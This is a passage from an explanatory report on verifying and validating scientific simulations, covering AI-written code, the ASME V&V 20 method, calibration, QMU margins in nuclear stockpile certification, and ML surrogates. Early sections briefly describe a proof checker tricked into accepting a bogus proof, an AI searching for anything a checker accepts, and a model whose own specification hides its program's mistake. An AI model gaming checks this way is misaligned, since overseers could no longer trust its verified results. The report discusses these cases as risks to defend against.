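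The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security firm got Lean to accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The proof used an option that makes the checker rely on Lean's compiler as well as its small core. A reviewer can ask Lean to list everything a proof assumes, and that list would have shown the extra assumption. Checking important proofs with a second, independent checker is a sensible precaution, especially if an AI has spent days searching for anything the first one will accept.

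### Code that AI writes or translates

Laboratories have a lot of old Fortran that they would like to move to languages better suited to newer machines, and language models can translate it quickly. The reported success rate of such translations depends heavily on how they are checked. A translation may compile but fail its tests, or pass its tests but give different answers for inputs the tests do not cover. For example, Fortran normally numbers array elements from one and C++ from zero, so a slip in translation can leave out a boundary point, and the result may still look reasonable.

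Comparing the translated program with the original on many inputs is a strong check for this kind of mistake. Like a regression test, it cannot find mistakes already in the original, so the new program still needs an order-of-accuracy test.

AI-written scientific software can be very good when people test it properly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code to create a network verifier, vibecheck, in two months. It came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 contest, ahead of several that university teams had developed over many years. The contest was demanding because the organizers ran the tools themselves on thousands of problems and penalized wrong answers heavily. Few scientific codes undergo comparable testing. In 2023, Gokhale and colleagues recommended safety "guard-rails" wherever developers use AI-generated code.

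### When AI writes the specification too

If the same model writes a program, its tests and its specification, one misunderstanding can affect all three. This could happen with the cover program. A natural specification for it is the energy check from the previous section, which requires the heat stored in the cover to equal the heat from the fire, enough to raise the cover's average temperature by 150 °C.

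Suppose a model writes the program with the half-layer mistake, then writes a specification that also counts the outer point as a whole layer when adding up the stored heat. The two sides balance exactly, so a proof checker will accept a proof that they balance for every fire and every thickness, even though the program is wrong. If someone else writes the specification and counts the outer point correctly, the average temperature on a nine-point grid rises by only about 134 °C, and the balance cannot be proved.

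The rate at which models write bad specifications is harder to determine. ScienceToStartup summarizes a 2026 study in which Claude Code wrote specifications for a set of programming problems. The researchers judged 98.8% of them "arguably valid", but only 81.3% passed the benchmark's scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version. Faults in the reference versions or the scoring may explain some of the gap, but it also shows that competent people can disagree about whether a specification is right. Specifications for a simulation code would be much harder to judge than those for short programming exercises.

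Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their argument is convincing. *Pre-QED* similarly advises reviewing the harness and the exact theorem, and holds that the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof need almost no review.

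A laboratory should preferably start that review from something the model did not write, such as a conservation law, an exact solution or a measured result. Using a second AI model to write the specification is better than using the same one, but both may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks and code.

Ordinary tests can also check a specification. In the October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard one to check whether it also behaved like real Python. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The two interpreters disagreed on the remaining programs, around 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

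## Comparing simulations with experiments

Even if a proof shows that the insulating-cover program follows the heat equation, someone still has to heat a real cover and measure it.

### From a question to a test

Validation starts with the intended use. For the cover, we again compare the temperature of the inner face after ten minutes, because a model can predict the outer face's temperature correctly and still be wrong about how much heat passes through. The test conditions must also suit the intended use. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the example of a city traffic model, which needs data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning.

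The laboratory then has to state how accurate the model must be. If the simulated temperature is 105 °C and the limit is 120 °C, it might require that the model never underpredict the temperature by more than 10 °C. Oberkampf and colleagues call such requirements "an ethereal and ever-changing goal", because they depend on budgets, schedules and the decision maker's tolerance for risk. That seems a good reason to write the requirement down before the test, so that the result can't influence it.

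An ordinary product test, such as putting the component in a fire, shows whether it survives but not by how many degrees. A validation experiment tests the model, so the experimenters also have to measure the model's inputs: the heat reaching the outer face, the thickness of this particular cover, the conductivity of material from the same batch, and the starting temperature. Simulations help them decide where to put the temperature sensors. Just inside the outer face, the simulated temperature changes by 20 degrees per millimeter, so a slightly misplaced sensor would be useless there. Near the inner face, the temperature hardly changes with depth, so a small placement error matters much less.

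The modelers need the measured inputs, but they should predict the result before they see it. They make many defensible choices about the mesh, the material data and the edges of the cover, and people who know the result are tempted to stop adjusting these choices once the simulation matches it.

Oberkampf and colleagues describe two ways to accept a model after comparing it with experiments. Either its estimated error meets the requirement over the whole range of use, or the laboratory narrows that range until it does, for example by approving the cover model only for fires of up to ten minutes. Otherwise the laboratory has to improve the model or the experiment and repeat the comparison.

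### From material samples to whole systems

Most laboratories could not afford a full-scale test for every question, so they build a hierarchy of experiments. For the cover, the hierarchy might start with a material sample in a small furnace, then move to a flat slab heated on one side, a cover screwed onto a dummy component, and finally a complete weapon in a fuel fire. Reactor engineers call a test of one phenomenon a "separate-effects test" and a test of a whole system an "integral-effects test."

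Data become scarcer as tests approach the full system. A laboratory can run dozens of furnace tests, but a full-scale fire test destroys expensive hardware, and wind makes the flames hard to control. Sensors inside a real weapon may also disturb what they measure. If the test disagrees with the simulation, the cause could be the fire, the screws, the charring or a gap that opened between two parts. Even if they agree, the simulation may still be wrong, because two errors may have canceled.

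Tests at the bottom are cleaner, but they can't reveal problems that arise only when parts interact. A model could be right about both the slab and the screws and still fail to predict how charring loosens the screws.

Engineers sometimes test a smaller copy of the system instead. According to the heat equation, a cover half as thick will reach the same temperatures if it receives twice the heat flow for a quarter of the time. But the chemical reactions that cause charring don't speed up to match, so the thinner cover might char much less than the full-size one. ASME (2026) has a standard, VVUQ 30.1, for analyzing such differences between nuclear test facilities and real plants.

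ASME calls the set of tested conditions the validation domain. An analyst interpolates when the intended use lies between tested conditions and extrapolates when it lies outside them, where the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

### The ASME calculation

ASME's V&V 20 standard, now called VVUQ 20, gives the most widely taught method for a single comparison between a simulation and an experiment. It grew out of a US Navy research program that ran from 1996 to 2000 and examined whether certain flow codes could be trusted in designing the next generation of ships. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, explains the method in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*.

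Call the simulated result S and the measured result D. The comparison error is

E = S − D

Four errors contribute to it:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

These come from the model itself, its inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement. Only the first shows whether the equations are good enough. Nobody knows the other three exactly, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each, which is roughly its typical size. If the three are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

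u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then probably lies within E ± u_val.

Suppose the simulation of the cover gives 105 °C and the experiment gives 100 °C. The numerical uncertainty, from a grid study like those described earlier, is 1 degree. If the engineers know the conductivity to within 5% and the heat flow to within 1%, these shift the simulated temperature by about 2.9 and 0.9 degrees, which combine to an input uncertainty of 3. The measurement uncertainty is 2. So

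E = 105 − 100 = 5

u_val = √(1² + 3² + 2²) = √14 ≈ 3.7

The model error is 5 ± 3.7 degrees, or between 1.3 and 8.7 degrees, where 3.7 is one standard uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model error has about a 95% chance of lying within two standard uncertainties, between −2.5 and 12.5 degrees. Because this range includes both zero and errors as large as 12 degrees, the test does not clearly show whether the model is right or wrong.

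Whether the model is accurate enough depends on its use. It is at worst 2.5 degrees too cool, so under these conditions it meets the requirement of never being more than 10 degrees too cool. It would not be accurate enough to set off a heat alarm if the alarm needed predictions within 10 degrees in either direction.

The calculation also shows that money would be better spent on measuring the conductivity more accurately than on improving the thermometer. Even a perfect thermometer would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 3.7 to 3.2 degrees, because the largest part comes from the inputs.

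Coleman limits the method to the conditions of the experiment. For other conditions, Sandia National Laboratories separates "traveling" uncertainties, which belong to the model and carry over to new uses, from those that do not. Uncertainty about the conductivity applies to every cover made of that material, while the error of one laboratory's thermometer has no effect on a real fire.

### How poor measurements flatter a model

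Some analysts count a model as validated if the comparison error is smaller than the combined uncertainty. A worse experiment makes this test easier to pass. If the laboratory uses a crude thermometer with an uncertainty of 10 degrees, the combined uncertainty rises to 10.5 degrees. The comparison error of 5 degrees is well below that, so the model passes. If the laboratory instead reduces the numerical and input uncertainties to 1 degree each and the measurement uncertainty to 0.5, the combined uncertainty is 1.5 degrees. The error is then more than three times the uncertainty, so the model is clearly wrong.

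The laboratory can avoid this problem by comparing the whole range of possible model errors with the requirement. With the crude thermometer, the range at two standard uncertainties is −16 to 26 degrees. The model's prediction could be 16 degrees too low, so the laboratory can't accept the model on this evidence.

Other metrics compare whole distributions, which makes sense when real covers vary. For every temperature, the analyst plots the fraction of predictions at or below it, then does the same for the measurements. The area between the two curves is the mismatch, in degrees. If predictions and measurements are normally distributed around 105 °C and 100 °C, each with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the area is 5 °C.

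If a noisy thermometer widens the spread of the measurements to 10 degrees, the area rises to about 7. It would rise by the same amount if the model predicted a spread of 10 degrees. So noise usually makes the model look worse here instead of hiding its error. But the metric cannot separate noise from real variation. If the model has the right average but predicts far too much variation, a noisy thermometer can make the curves match perfectly.

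These metrics also need plenty of data. With only one measurement, the measured "curve" is a single step, so even a perfect model with a spread of 3 degrees has a mismatch of at least 2.4 degrees. ASME has added a metric, VVUQ 20.1, that combines comparisons at many places or times, whose errors may be related, into one assessment.

### Blind predictions of cracking metal

Blind exercises are a good test of a whole field because modelers cannot adjust their predictions to fit results they have not seen. In the first Sandia Fracture Challenge, in 2012, thirteen teams had four months to predict how a notched steel plate with three holes would tear. Sandia gave them data from standard tests of the same steel and then pulled the plates apart.

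Nearly all the teams predicted the force at the first crack to within the scatter of the experiments, but only a few predicted how far the notch had opened by then. The force was easier to predict because it was almost constant around that moment, so a team could be wrong about the timing and still predict the force correctly. For the second crack, seven teams predicted the force and only one predicted the opening.

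Nine of the ten plates in Sandia's main set cracked along one path and the tenth along another. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues) attributes the difference to small variations in the position of the holes. The tenth plate matched the drawing most closely. No team had varied the dimensions within the manufacturing tolerance before submitting its prediction, although this is a standard way to estimate input uncertainty.

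Sandia ran two more challenges. In 2014, fourteen teams predicted the tearing of a titanium sheet at two loading speeds, this time with measurements of the actual specimens. They did better overall, which Kramer and colleagues attribute to experience and more calibration data. Few teams gave uncertainty bounds.

The 2016 challenge used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities. Fourteen institutions submitted 21 predictions, all with the right crack path. Only two predicted a curve of force against stretching that stayed between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the tests. Predicted strains at particular places on the surface tended to be too high early on and too low near failure. Some participants had misread the questions, and the organizers later found several clerical errors.

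The teams probably improved, but the three results do not measure by how much, because the material, the shape and the supplied data changed each time. The results do show that a model's apparent quality depends heavily on the quantity of interest. In 2016, a user could have trusted any of the predictions for the crack path but should have been much more cautious about using them for the local strain.

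### Why a measurement cannot be used twice

Lowering the conductivity by about 9% would bring the simulated cover temperature to the measured 100 °C and make E zero. This match would not be evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the analyst would have chosen the conductivity to produce it. As with the coarse grid in the first section, the fit could hide another error, such as heat leaking out through the inner face.

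If no plausible conductivity can match ten measurements at once, the failed fit shows that something else is wrong with the model. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the model is right, especially if it has many adjustable parameters.

The usual remedy is to hold some data back from calibration. Groundwater modelers, for example, often calibrate on half of their data and check the model against the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, point out that the model usually does poorly on this check, so the modelers tune it again and the second half becomes calibration data. Kelly, Rider and colleagues, in *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, a Sandia position paper, ask whether specialists can agree on "how not to cheat in calibration". Recording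 every use of the held-back data would at least make repeated tuning visible.

### Adding a correction for the model's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to calibrate without assuming that the model is perfect. They treat each measurement z as a sum. In its simplest form,

z(x) = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the model's output, x stands for known conditions such as the thickness of a cover, and θ stands for unknown parameters such as its conductivity. The discrepancy δ(x) is the model's error even with the best parameters, and ε is measurement error.

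The discrepancy is an unknown curve, so analysts usually describe it with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. In the common version, the discrepancy is similar under nearby conditions, and its expected value returns to zero far from any data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of parameters and discrepancy.

Adding a correction to the model works well for predictions between data points. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes the method as still widely considered the gold standard for such predictions. But the measurements determine only the sum of the model and its correction, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

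O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows this with a simple machine. The model is that work equals β times effort. The true β, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) at effort x. Suppose that all the measurements lie between 0 and 4:

| Effort | Actual work | Model with β = 0.65 | Correction needed | Model with β = 0.565 | Correction needed |
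|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 1.13 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.26 | −0.09 |
| 10 (no data) | 4.33 | 6.50 | −2.17 | 5.65 | −1.32 |

With the right correction, any value of β, including these two, would match the data perfectly. There are no data at an effort of 10 to set the correction. If the correction has faded to zero there, the two versions predict 6.50 and 5.65, both far too high. Knowing the true efficiency doesn't help, because the error at that effort comes from the friction missing from the model.

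Fitting a model without a term for its discrepancy from reality is worse than including one, because more data only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong value. In O'Hagan's test with 91 measurements, the true value of β was 0.65, but fitting without the term gave 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, an error of more than six standard deviations. Including a simple discrepancy term widened the range of plausible values, but the range still missed 0.65.

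Outside knowledge can help separate a parameter's true value from the model's discrepancy. For example, an engineer knows that friction wastes no work at zero effort and wastes more as the effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true value only when they put realistic constraints of this kind on the discrepancy. Extrapolation requires even more knowledge, because the analyst has to know how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it.

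*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) splits the discrepancy into the part that remains at the true parameter values and the parts caused by wrong values. Li and Xiong report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chipmaking at temperatures far above those in their calibration data, much more accurate than those from existing methods. To separate the parts, they must first fix the average of the remaining discrepancy over chosen regions, and they suggest zero if the analyst knows nothing better. Zero is wrong for O'Hagan's machine, because friction makes the true discrepancy negative everywhere. Assuming a zero average over the whole range from 0 to 4 would give a β of about 0.575, hardly better than ordinary fitting. The method may work very well for the mirrors, but it depends on an assumption that analysts cannot check with the calibration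 data.

### Whether validation is possible at all

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system. They mainly discuss models of groundwater and rock, including those for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but say the same is no doubt true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

The argument is that a correct model's predictions will match the data, but a match doesn't prove that the model is correct. Concluding from a match that the model is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because someone who stays home on rainy days is at home. Several different models can fit the same data, and errors can cancel. A proof would be possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct, as in pure mathematics. Natural systems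 are open, since nobody can measure the rock everywhere and the climate above it may change.

A review examined five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modelers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in ways they did not anticipate. Five studies is a small sample, but the models had fitted past data well.

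At the time, the Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the objection is decisive against that definition. It is much weaker against the definition used here, which treats validation as a judgment that a model is accurate enough for a particular use. The heat equation ignores atoms, so it is false in detail, but an engineer can still show that it predicts a cover's temperature to within 10 degrees under tested conditions.

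A Sandia team had already made a similar argument in 1991. It described validation as "a process of building confidence in models" and required a model only to be adequate for a given purpose, in that case compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this assumes the rules are adequate. They also objected that words like "validate" encourage modelers to claim a positive result. Both points are fair. A laboratory can address the second by stating the use, the conditions and the measured error whenever it calls a model validated.

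The reply is weakest for extrapolation. If a store has to hold waste for thousands of years, no experiment covers the intended use, and the judgment of adequacy depends on assumptions like those about friction in O'Hagan's machine. The two sides also disagreed about which experiments to run. The Sandia team thought it wasted resources to test a model under conditions that did not matter for compliance. Oreskes and colleagues wanted tests in a wide variety of circumstances, because varied successes make a hidden flaw less likely. The Sandia team's approach makes sense for a use well inside the tested range, but varied tests seem worth the money for extrapolation, since a few measurements at higher effort would have revealed the friction in O'Hagan's machine.

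## Uncertainty and safety margins in decisions without full tests

Experiments show how well the insulating-cover model predicts temperatures in staged fires. But the decision concerns a future fire of unknown strength and covers that may not exist yet. The engineer therefore needs both a best estimate of the temperature and the range that the uncertain inputs could produce.

### From uncertain inputs to an uncertain temperature

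The most direct method is random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method. The engineer gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, then runs the simulation many times, each time drawing a new random value for every input from its distribution. The fraction of runs that end above 120 °C estimates the probability of failure.

Suppose the heat flow from the fire has a standard deviation of 10%, the conductivity 5% and the heat capacity 2%, and all three follow normal distributions. The temperature of the inner face then has a standard deviation of about 9.4 degrees around 105 °C, and about 6% of runs exceed the limit. The standard error of that 6% is 2.4 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.24 points with 10,000.

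The cover program can do 10,000 runs in minutes, but a simulation that takes a day per run would need 27 years to do them one after another. Careful sampling somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. In Latin hypercube sampling, for example, an engineer with time for 100 runs divides each input's range into 100 equally likely slices and samples each slice once, so the runs cover every input's full range.

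That is often still too many runs for codes that need a lot of computing time, so analysts fit a surrogate to the runs they can complete and sample the surrogate instead. The surrogate's errors affect the answer, especially near the limit. A surrogate that predicted temperatures 2 degrees too low would lower the estimated probability of failure from 6% to 4%.

Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs matter most. For the cover, the engineer can change one input at a time by its standard deviation:

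| Input | Standard deviation | Change in temperature | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 10% | 8.5 °C | 82% |
| Conductivity | 5% | 2.9 °C | 9% |
| Heat capacity | 2% | 2.9 °C | 9% |

Knowing the conductivity perfectly would reduce the total uncertainty only from 9.4 degrees to 9.0. The conductivity was the largest source of uncertainty in the validation experiment, but the laboratory controlled the heat flow there.

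Changing one input at a time can miss interactions. If hot gas gets past the cover only when a seal has shrunk and the pressure is also high, changing either one alone has no effect. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for 20 inputs would take more than a million runs. Variance-based methods instead vary all the inputs together and compute, for each input x,

S = Var(E[T | x]) / Var(T)

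The first-order Sobol index of an input x is the share of the variance in the temperature T that would disappear, on average, if the engineer learned the exact value of x. A second index also includes the effects of interactions between x and other inputs.

### Keeping ignorance apart from variation

The 6% figure mixes aleatory uncertainty about the fire with epistemic uncertainty about the material. Suppose now that the engineer knows only that the conductivity lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and that the heat capacity is known exactly. Sampling the fires separately for each possible conductivity gives:

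| Conductivity | Probability that a fire overheats the component |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 4.3% |
| 0.11 | 15% |

If the engineer treats all conductivities in the range as equally likely, the average probability is 5.5%. But the true probability could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 15%, and a decision maker would probably want to know that. The interval also helps the engineer decide what to do next, because measuring the conductivity would narrow it and studying more fires would not. Finding the interval takes more computation because the engineer has to repeat the whole set of random runs for each conductivity, which is another reason to use a surrogate.

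The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009), a review that Congress requested, shows why it matters whether uncertainty about weapons comes from variation among devices or from lack of knowledge about them. In one hypothetical stockpile, loose manufacturing makes 10% of the devices fail. In another, the devices are all alike, and experts are 90% confident that they all work. If two devices are used, the chance that at least one works is 99% in the first stockpile but still 90% in the second. The reviewers suggest that the laboratories investigate whether reporting a "probability of frequency" would be useful. For the first stockpile, the report would say it is almost certain that 90% of devices work. For the second, it would give a 90% probability that all of them work and a 10% probability that none do.

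Unlike an interval, that format requires a probability for each possible state of the world. An interval seems safer when the experts have no good basis for those probabilities, although its end points may also be guesses.

### Gates, margins and uncertainties

The weapons laboratories use a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to apply the old engineering idea of a safety margin to a chain of events that nobody can test from start to finish.

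Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, explain why ordinary error analysis is not enough. That analysis multiplies each input's uncertainty by the output's sensitivity to it, as in the table for the cover, and assumes that the output changes smoothly. But a gasoline engine loses all power when the spark energy falls below the level needed to ignite the fuel, while extra energy above that level makes almost no difference. Measurements with strong sparks do not reveal this "cliff".

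A performance gate is the range of values that a performance measure must fall within for the weapon to work. Often the gate is just a minimum, such as a minimum spark energy. The National Academies' *Overview* of QMU defines the margin M as the best estimate of performance at the low end of the normal operating range, minus the best estimate of the minimum. The uncertainty U is the uncertainty in the performance plus the uncertainty in the minimum. For example, if a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10, then M is 50 volts, U is 15 volts, and M/U is about 3.3.

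Now take a gate that requires at least 100 units of some quantity. The simulation predicts 120, and the total uncertainty is 8:

M = 120 − 100 = 20

M/U = 20/8 = 2.5

Suppose a reviewer then notices that the team never estimated the error from its coarse grid, which is another 8. Adding the two errors raises U to 16 and lowers M/U to 1.25. The device has not changed, but the gap between the lowest credible performance and the highest credible requirement has shrunk from 12 units to 4. If the two sources of error are independent, the team might instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a U of 11.3 and a ratio of 1.8, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the omitted error.

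### How the method entered the yearly assessment

Los Alamos and Livermore began using QMU in 2001. By 2006 NNSA had endorsed it as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO recommended that the three laboratories agree on a technical approach. NNSA accepted that it had to manage the method better but complained that it had received no credit for its successes.

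The method had not spread far by 2007. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that that year's assessment explicitly applied it to one measure per warhead. This measure compared the energy released by the primary, the first stage of the weapon, with the minimum needed to set off the second stage reliably. A Sandia representative described the laboratory that summer as "one percent QMU-ized".

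Even so, QMU affected some decisions. The W88 warhead had a small margin because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight, and Los Alamos's analysis led to two design changes to increase that margin. The laboratory also closed an investigation that had been open for nine years. QMU can also help schedule maintenance. Tracking M/U as a warhead's bottle of gas ages shows when to replace it.

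Congress had asked for the review partly because NNSA wanted to use QMU to help certify a new design, the reliable replacement warhead, without a nuclear test. The reviewers, who finished in 2008, called QMU "sound and valuable" but found large gaps in the estimates of U. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories mostly varied the input parameters and observed how the output changed. They did not estimate discretization errors in practice, so they could not separate these from errors in the physics and might spend years correcting the wrong one. The codes also relied on four adjustable "knobs" in place of physics nobody fully understood, and the list of performance gates was incomplete.

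The laboratories also defined the same terms differently. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* found that Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations and Livermore at one, so a Los Alamos ratio of 2.5 was equivalent to a Livermore ratio of 5. For the primary's minimum energy, Los Alamos required enough for the weapon to reach more than 80% of its total yield, while Livermore required enough for more than 90%.

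The laboratories' methods also differed. Los Alamos varied the inputs for one weapon at a time, while Livermore tried to build a single model that explained the tests of many different primaries. Sandia could test many of its components directly, though not their response to a nearby nuclear explosion. The reviewers thought it was healthy for the laboratories to use different methods, but not different definitions. They had seen no organized attempt to compare the methods, and none of the laboratories had finished its written guidance. Kenneth Alvin of Sandia also says the implementation varies by laboratory and application.

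### Public statements in 2025 and 2026

The yearly assessment is now used in the political debate over resuming nuclear tests, which its designers probably did not expect. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) notes that the testing moratorium rests on the continuing judgment that tests are not needed. President Trump ordered a resumption of testing in October 2025. The next day Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, told senators that he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability, as Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe, reliable* (2025) reported. In March 2026 Correll backed the latest certification and saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). Officials were still working out how to carry out the president's order. Exchange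 Monitor reported that a full underground test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare and a simple one six to ten months.

These statements omit the margins behind their conclusions. The most informative recent document is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a short summary of a study of pits, the plutonium cores of primaries. It defines the end of a pit's life as the point when aging has caused an unacceptable loss of margin, which differs between weapons. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no relevant degradation. Researchers have since observed some effects, but the changes are gradual and do not call present performance into question. JASON expects updated margins and uncertainties for every weapon system by fiscal year 2030.

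The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says that NNSA tried to withhold the summary, although it was unclassified. The group opposes NNSA's case for urgently making new pits, and slow pit aging supports the group's position.

### What a ratio of 2.5 means

A ratio of margin to uncertainty has no fixed meaning as a probability. In the example with a margin of 20 units, the chance of falling short depends on what the analysts meant by U:

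| Meaning of U | Chance of failure if M/U = 2.5 | Chance of failure if M/U = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit on the error | None | None |
| Two standard deviations of a bell curve | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 160 |
| One standard deviation of a bell curve | 1 in 160 | 1 in 9 |
| Half-width of a Lorentzian, a curve with long tails | 1 in 8 | 1 in 5 |

The definition of M can vary too. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before taking the ratio, which turns 2.5 into 1.5.

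Defenders of the ratio reply that it was never meant to be a probability, and that the laboratories wanted it to be well above one. The National Academies consider it most useful for tracking one weapon over time, when the definitions stay the same. Eardley and colleagues likewise advise caution in using it to compare different weapons.

Computing a full probability distribution would not resolve the confusion. The analysts who showed such distributions to the reviewers had assumed that every value in an input's range was equally likely, which partly determined the shape of the result. A laboratory could probably avoid most of the confusion by stating the number of standard deviations and the assumed shape of the distribution next to every ratio, which would take almost no effort.

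### Expert judgment and missing effects

The second objection is that much of U comes from expert opinion. GAO reports that only a few of the more than one thousand past nuclear tests were designed to collect data on uncertainties in a particular part of the weapon, and the National Academies add that designers rarely tested near a performance threshold. Estimates of where that threshold lies therefore depend heavily on codes and on the people who adjust them.

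Eardley and colleagues suggest checking the experts' judgment against their record. From informal conversations, they guess that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, surprised the people who planned them. They contrast this with the Space Shuttle. NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 100,000, before the shuttle crashed twice in little more than a hundred flights. They think 2% is probably too high for today's weapons, which designers have studied more carefully than earlier ones.

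That figure is reassuring but weak evidence. Nobody had gone through the test records to count the surprises, and Eardley and colleagues recommend that an independent historian do so. The designers in those tests also quickly learned whether they were right, while a judgment made today about a 50-year-old pit may never be checked that way. Replacing judgment with statistics also has risks. JASON calls some statistical analyses of old data "difficult, and risky", because the original experiments were not designed to isolate the effects in question, and wants rigorous outside review before anyone relies on them.

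The most serious objection is that U covers only the effects that analysts thought to include. Even a discrepancy term, which corrects for a model's known mismatch with experiments, cannot reveal a failure that no experiment has produced. Focusing on the listed gates can also create new problems. The National Academies warn that a design change to increase the margin in yield could make a warhead less safe if its explosive is accidentally set off at one point.

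Larger margins protect against some unknown effects, which is a good reason to want a ratio of margin to uncertainty well above one. New kinds of tests can uncover other unknown effects. Sandia Lab News describes a machine that subjects hardware to acceleration, spin, vibration and shock all at once, because parts react differently to the combination than to each one separately.

Another safeguard is review by a second laboratory with its own codes and methods. The National Academies strongly favored this in 2008, because outside bodies could review the laboratories' approach but could not repeat the analysis. In an example from the later National Academies review, the newer equation of state mentioned in the first section gave worse results. Discussion within and between the laboratories then led staff to question it, which was likely to lead to a better code.

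The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory director to have a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the laboratory's annual assessment, and the director must summarize its findings in the yearly report. In "dual validation", a stronger form of review, a team from the other design laboratory receives all the test data, makes its own calculations, and pursues its own experiments. NNSA may set up such teams but does not have to.

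Requiring dual validation for the weapons with the smallest margins, and for any new design, would probably be worth the money. A red team can find a weak argument, but a team that repeats the calculation can find errors that the written argument does not show. The second team's independence is limited because both design laboratories rely on the same nuclear tests and much of the same physics. Only an experiment can reveal an effect that is missing from both laboratories' models. For aging plutonium, the most important experiments will compress the metal without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, at a facility in Nevada that is behind schedule. JASON wants them to begin before fiscal year 2030 if possible and no later than 2035.

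## Measuring the error of machine-learning models that replace simulations

A surrogate's errors carry over into any uncertainty study that samples it, so a laboratory has to measure those errors and identify their causes before relying on the model.

### Building a surrogate

The analyst decides which inputs can vary and how far, picks sets of input values, often by Latin hypercube sampling, and runs the simulation on each set. The analyst keeps some of the results out of training as a test set. The training program starts the network with random weights, compares its outputs with the simulation's on the remaining results, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average squared difference. It repeats the comparison and adjustment many thousands of times.

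In *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi built a surrogate this way to predict the lift and drag on a standard wing section. Its inputs are the air speed, the angle of the wing, and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. They compared the surrogate's accuracy near the edges of the sampled region with its accuracy further inside. This comparison is sensible because a point at the edge has training runs on only one side.

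A neural network can also replace just the slowest part of a simulation. *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling* (He, Perego and colleagues, 2023) does this for the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The glacier's speed depends on friction at its base, which nobody can measure directly. A conventional code tracks the ice's thickness and, at each time step, calls a network that predicts the ice's velocity from the friction and current thickness. The training data came from 100-year simulations with 280 random friction patterns, and another 20 patterns were used for testing.

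The hybrid model took 24 seconds per run instead of 123. Over the 100 years that the training data covered, its ice thickness stayed within 3% of the conventional code's, and its ice loss within about 10%. However, a smaller average error in velocity did not guarantee a more accurate quantity of interest. A training method that put extra weight on the places where the network did badly cut the test error by 40%, but it also seemed to make the hybrid model slightly underestimate ice loss.

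Putting a network inside a solver can also add an iterative error. *Explainable Machine Learning for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling in Compressible Fluid Flows*, by Balakrishnan, Rider and colleagues, describes a learned correction to a turbulence model at Sandia. Training alternates between solving the flow and relearning the correction. The team stopped after ten rounds without full convergence, which leaves an error that testing the network alone would not reveal.

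### Neural operators and physics-informed networks

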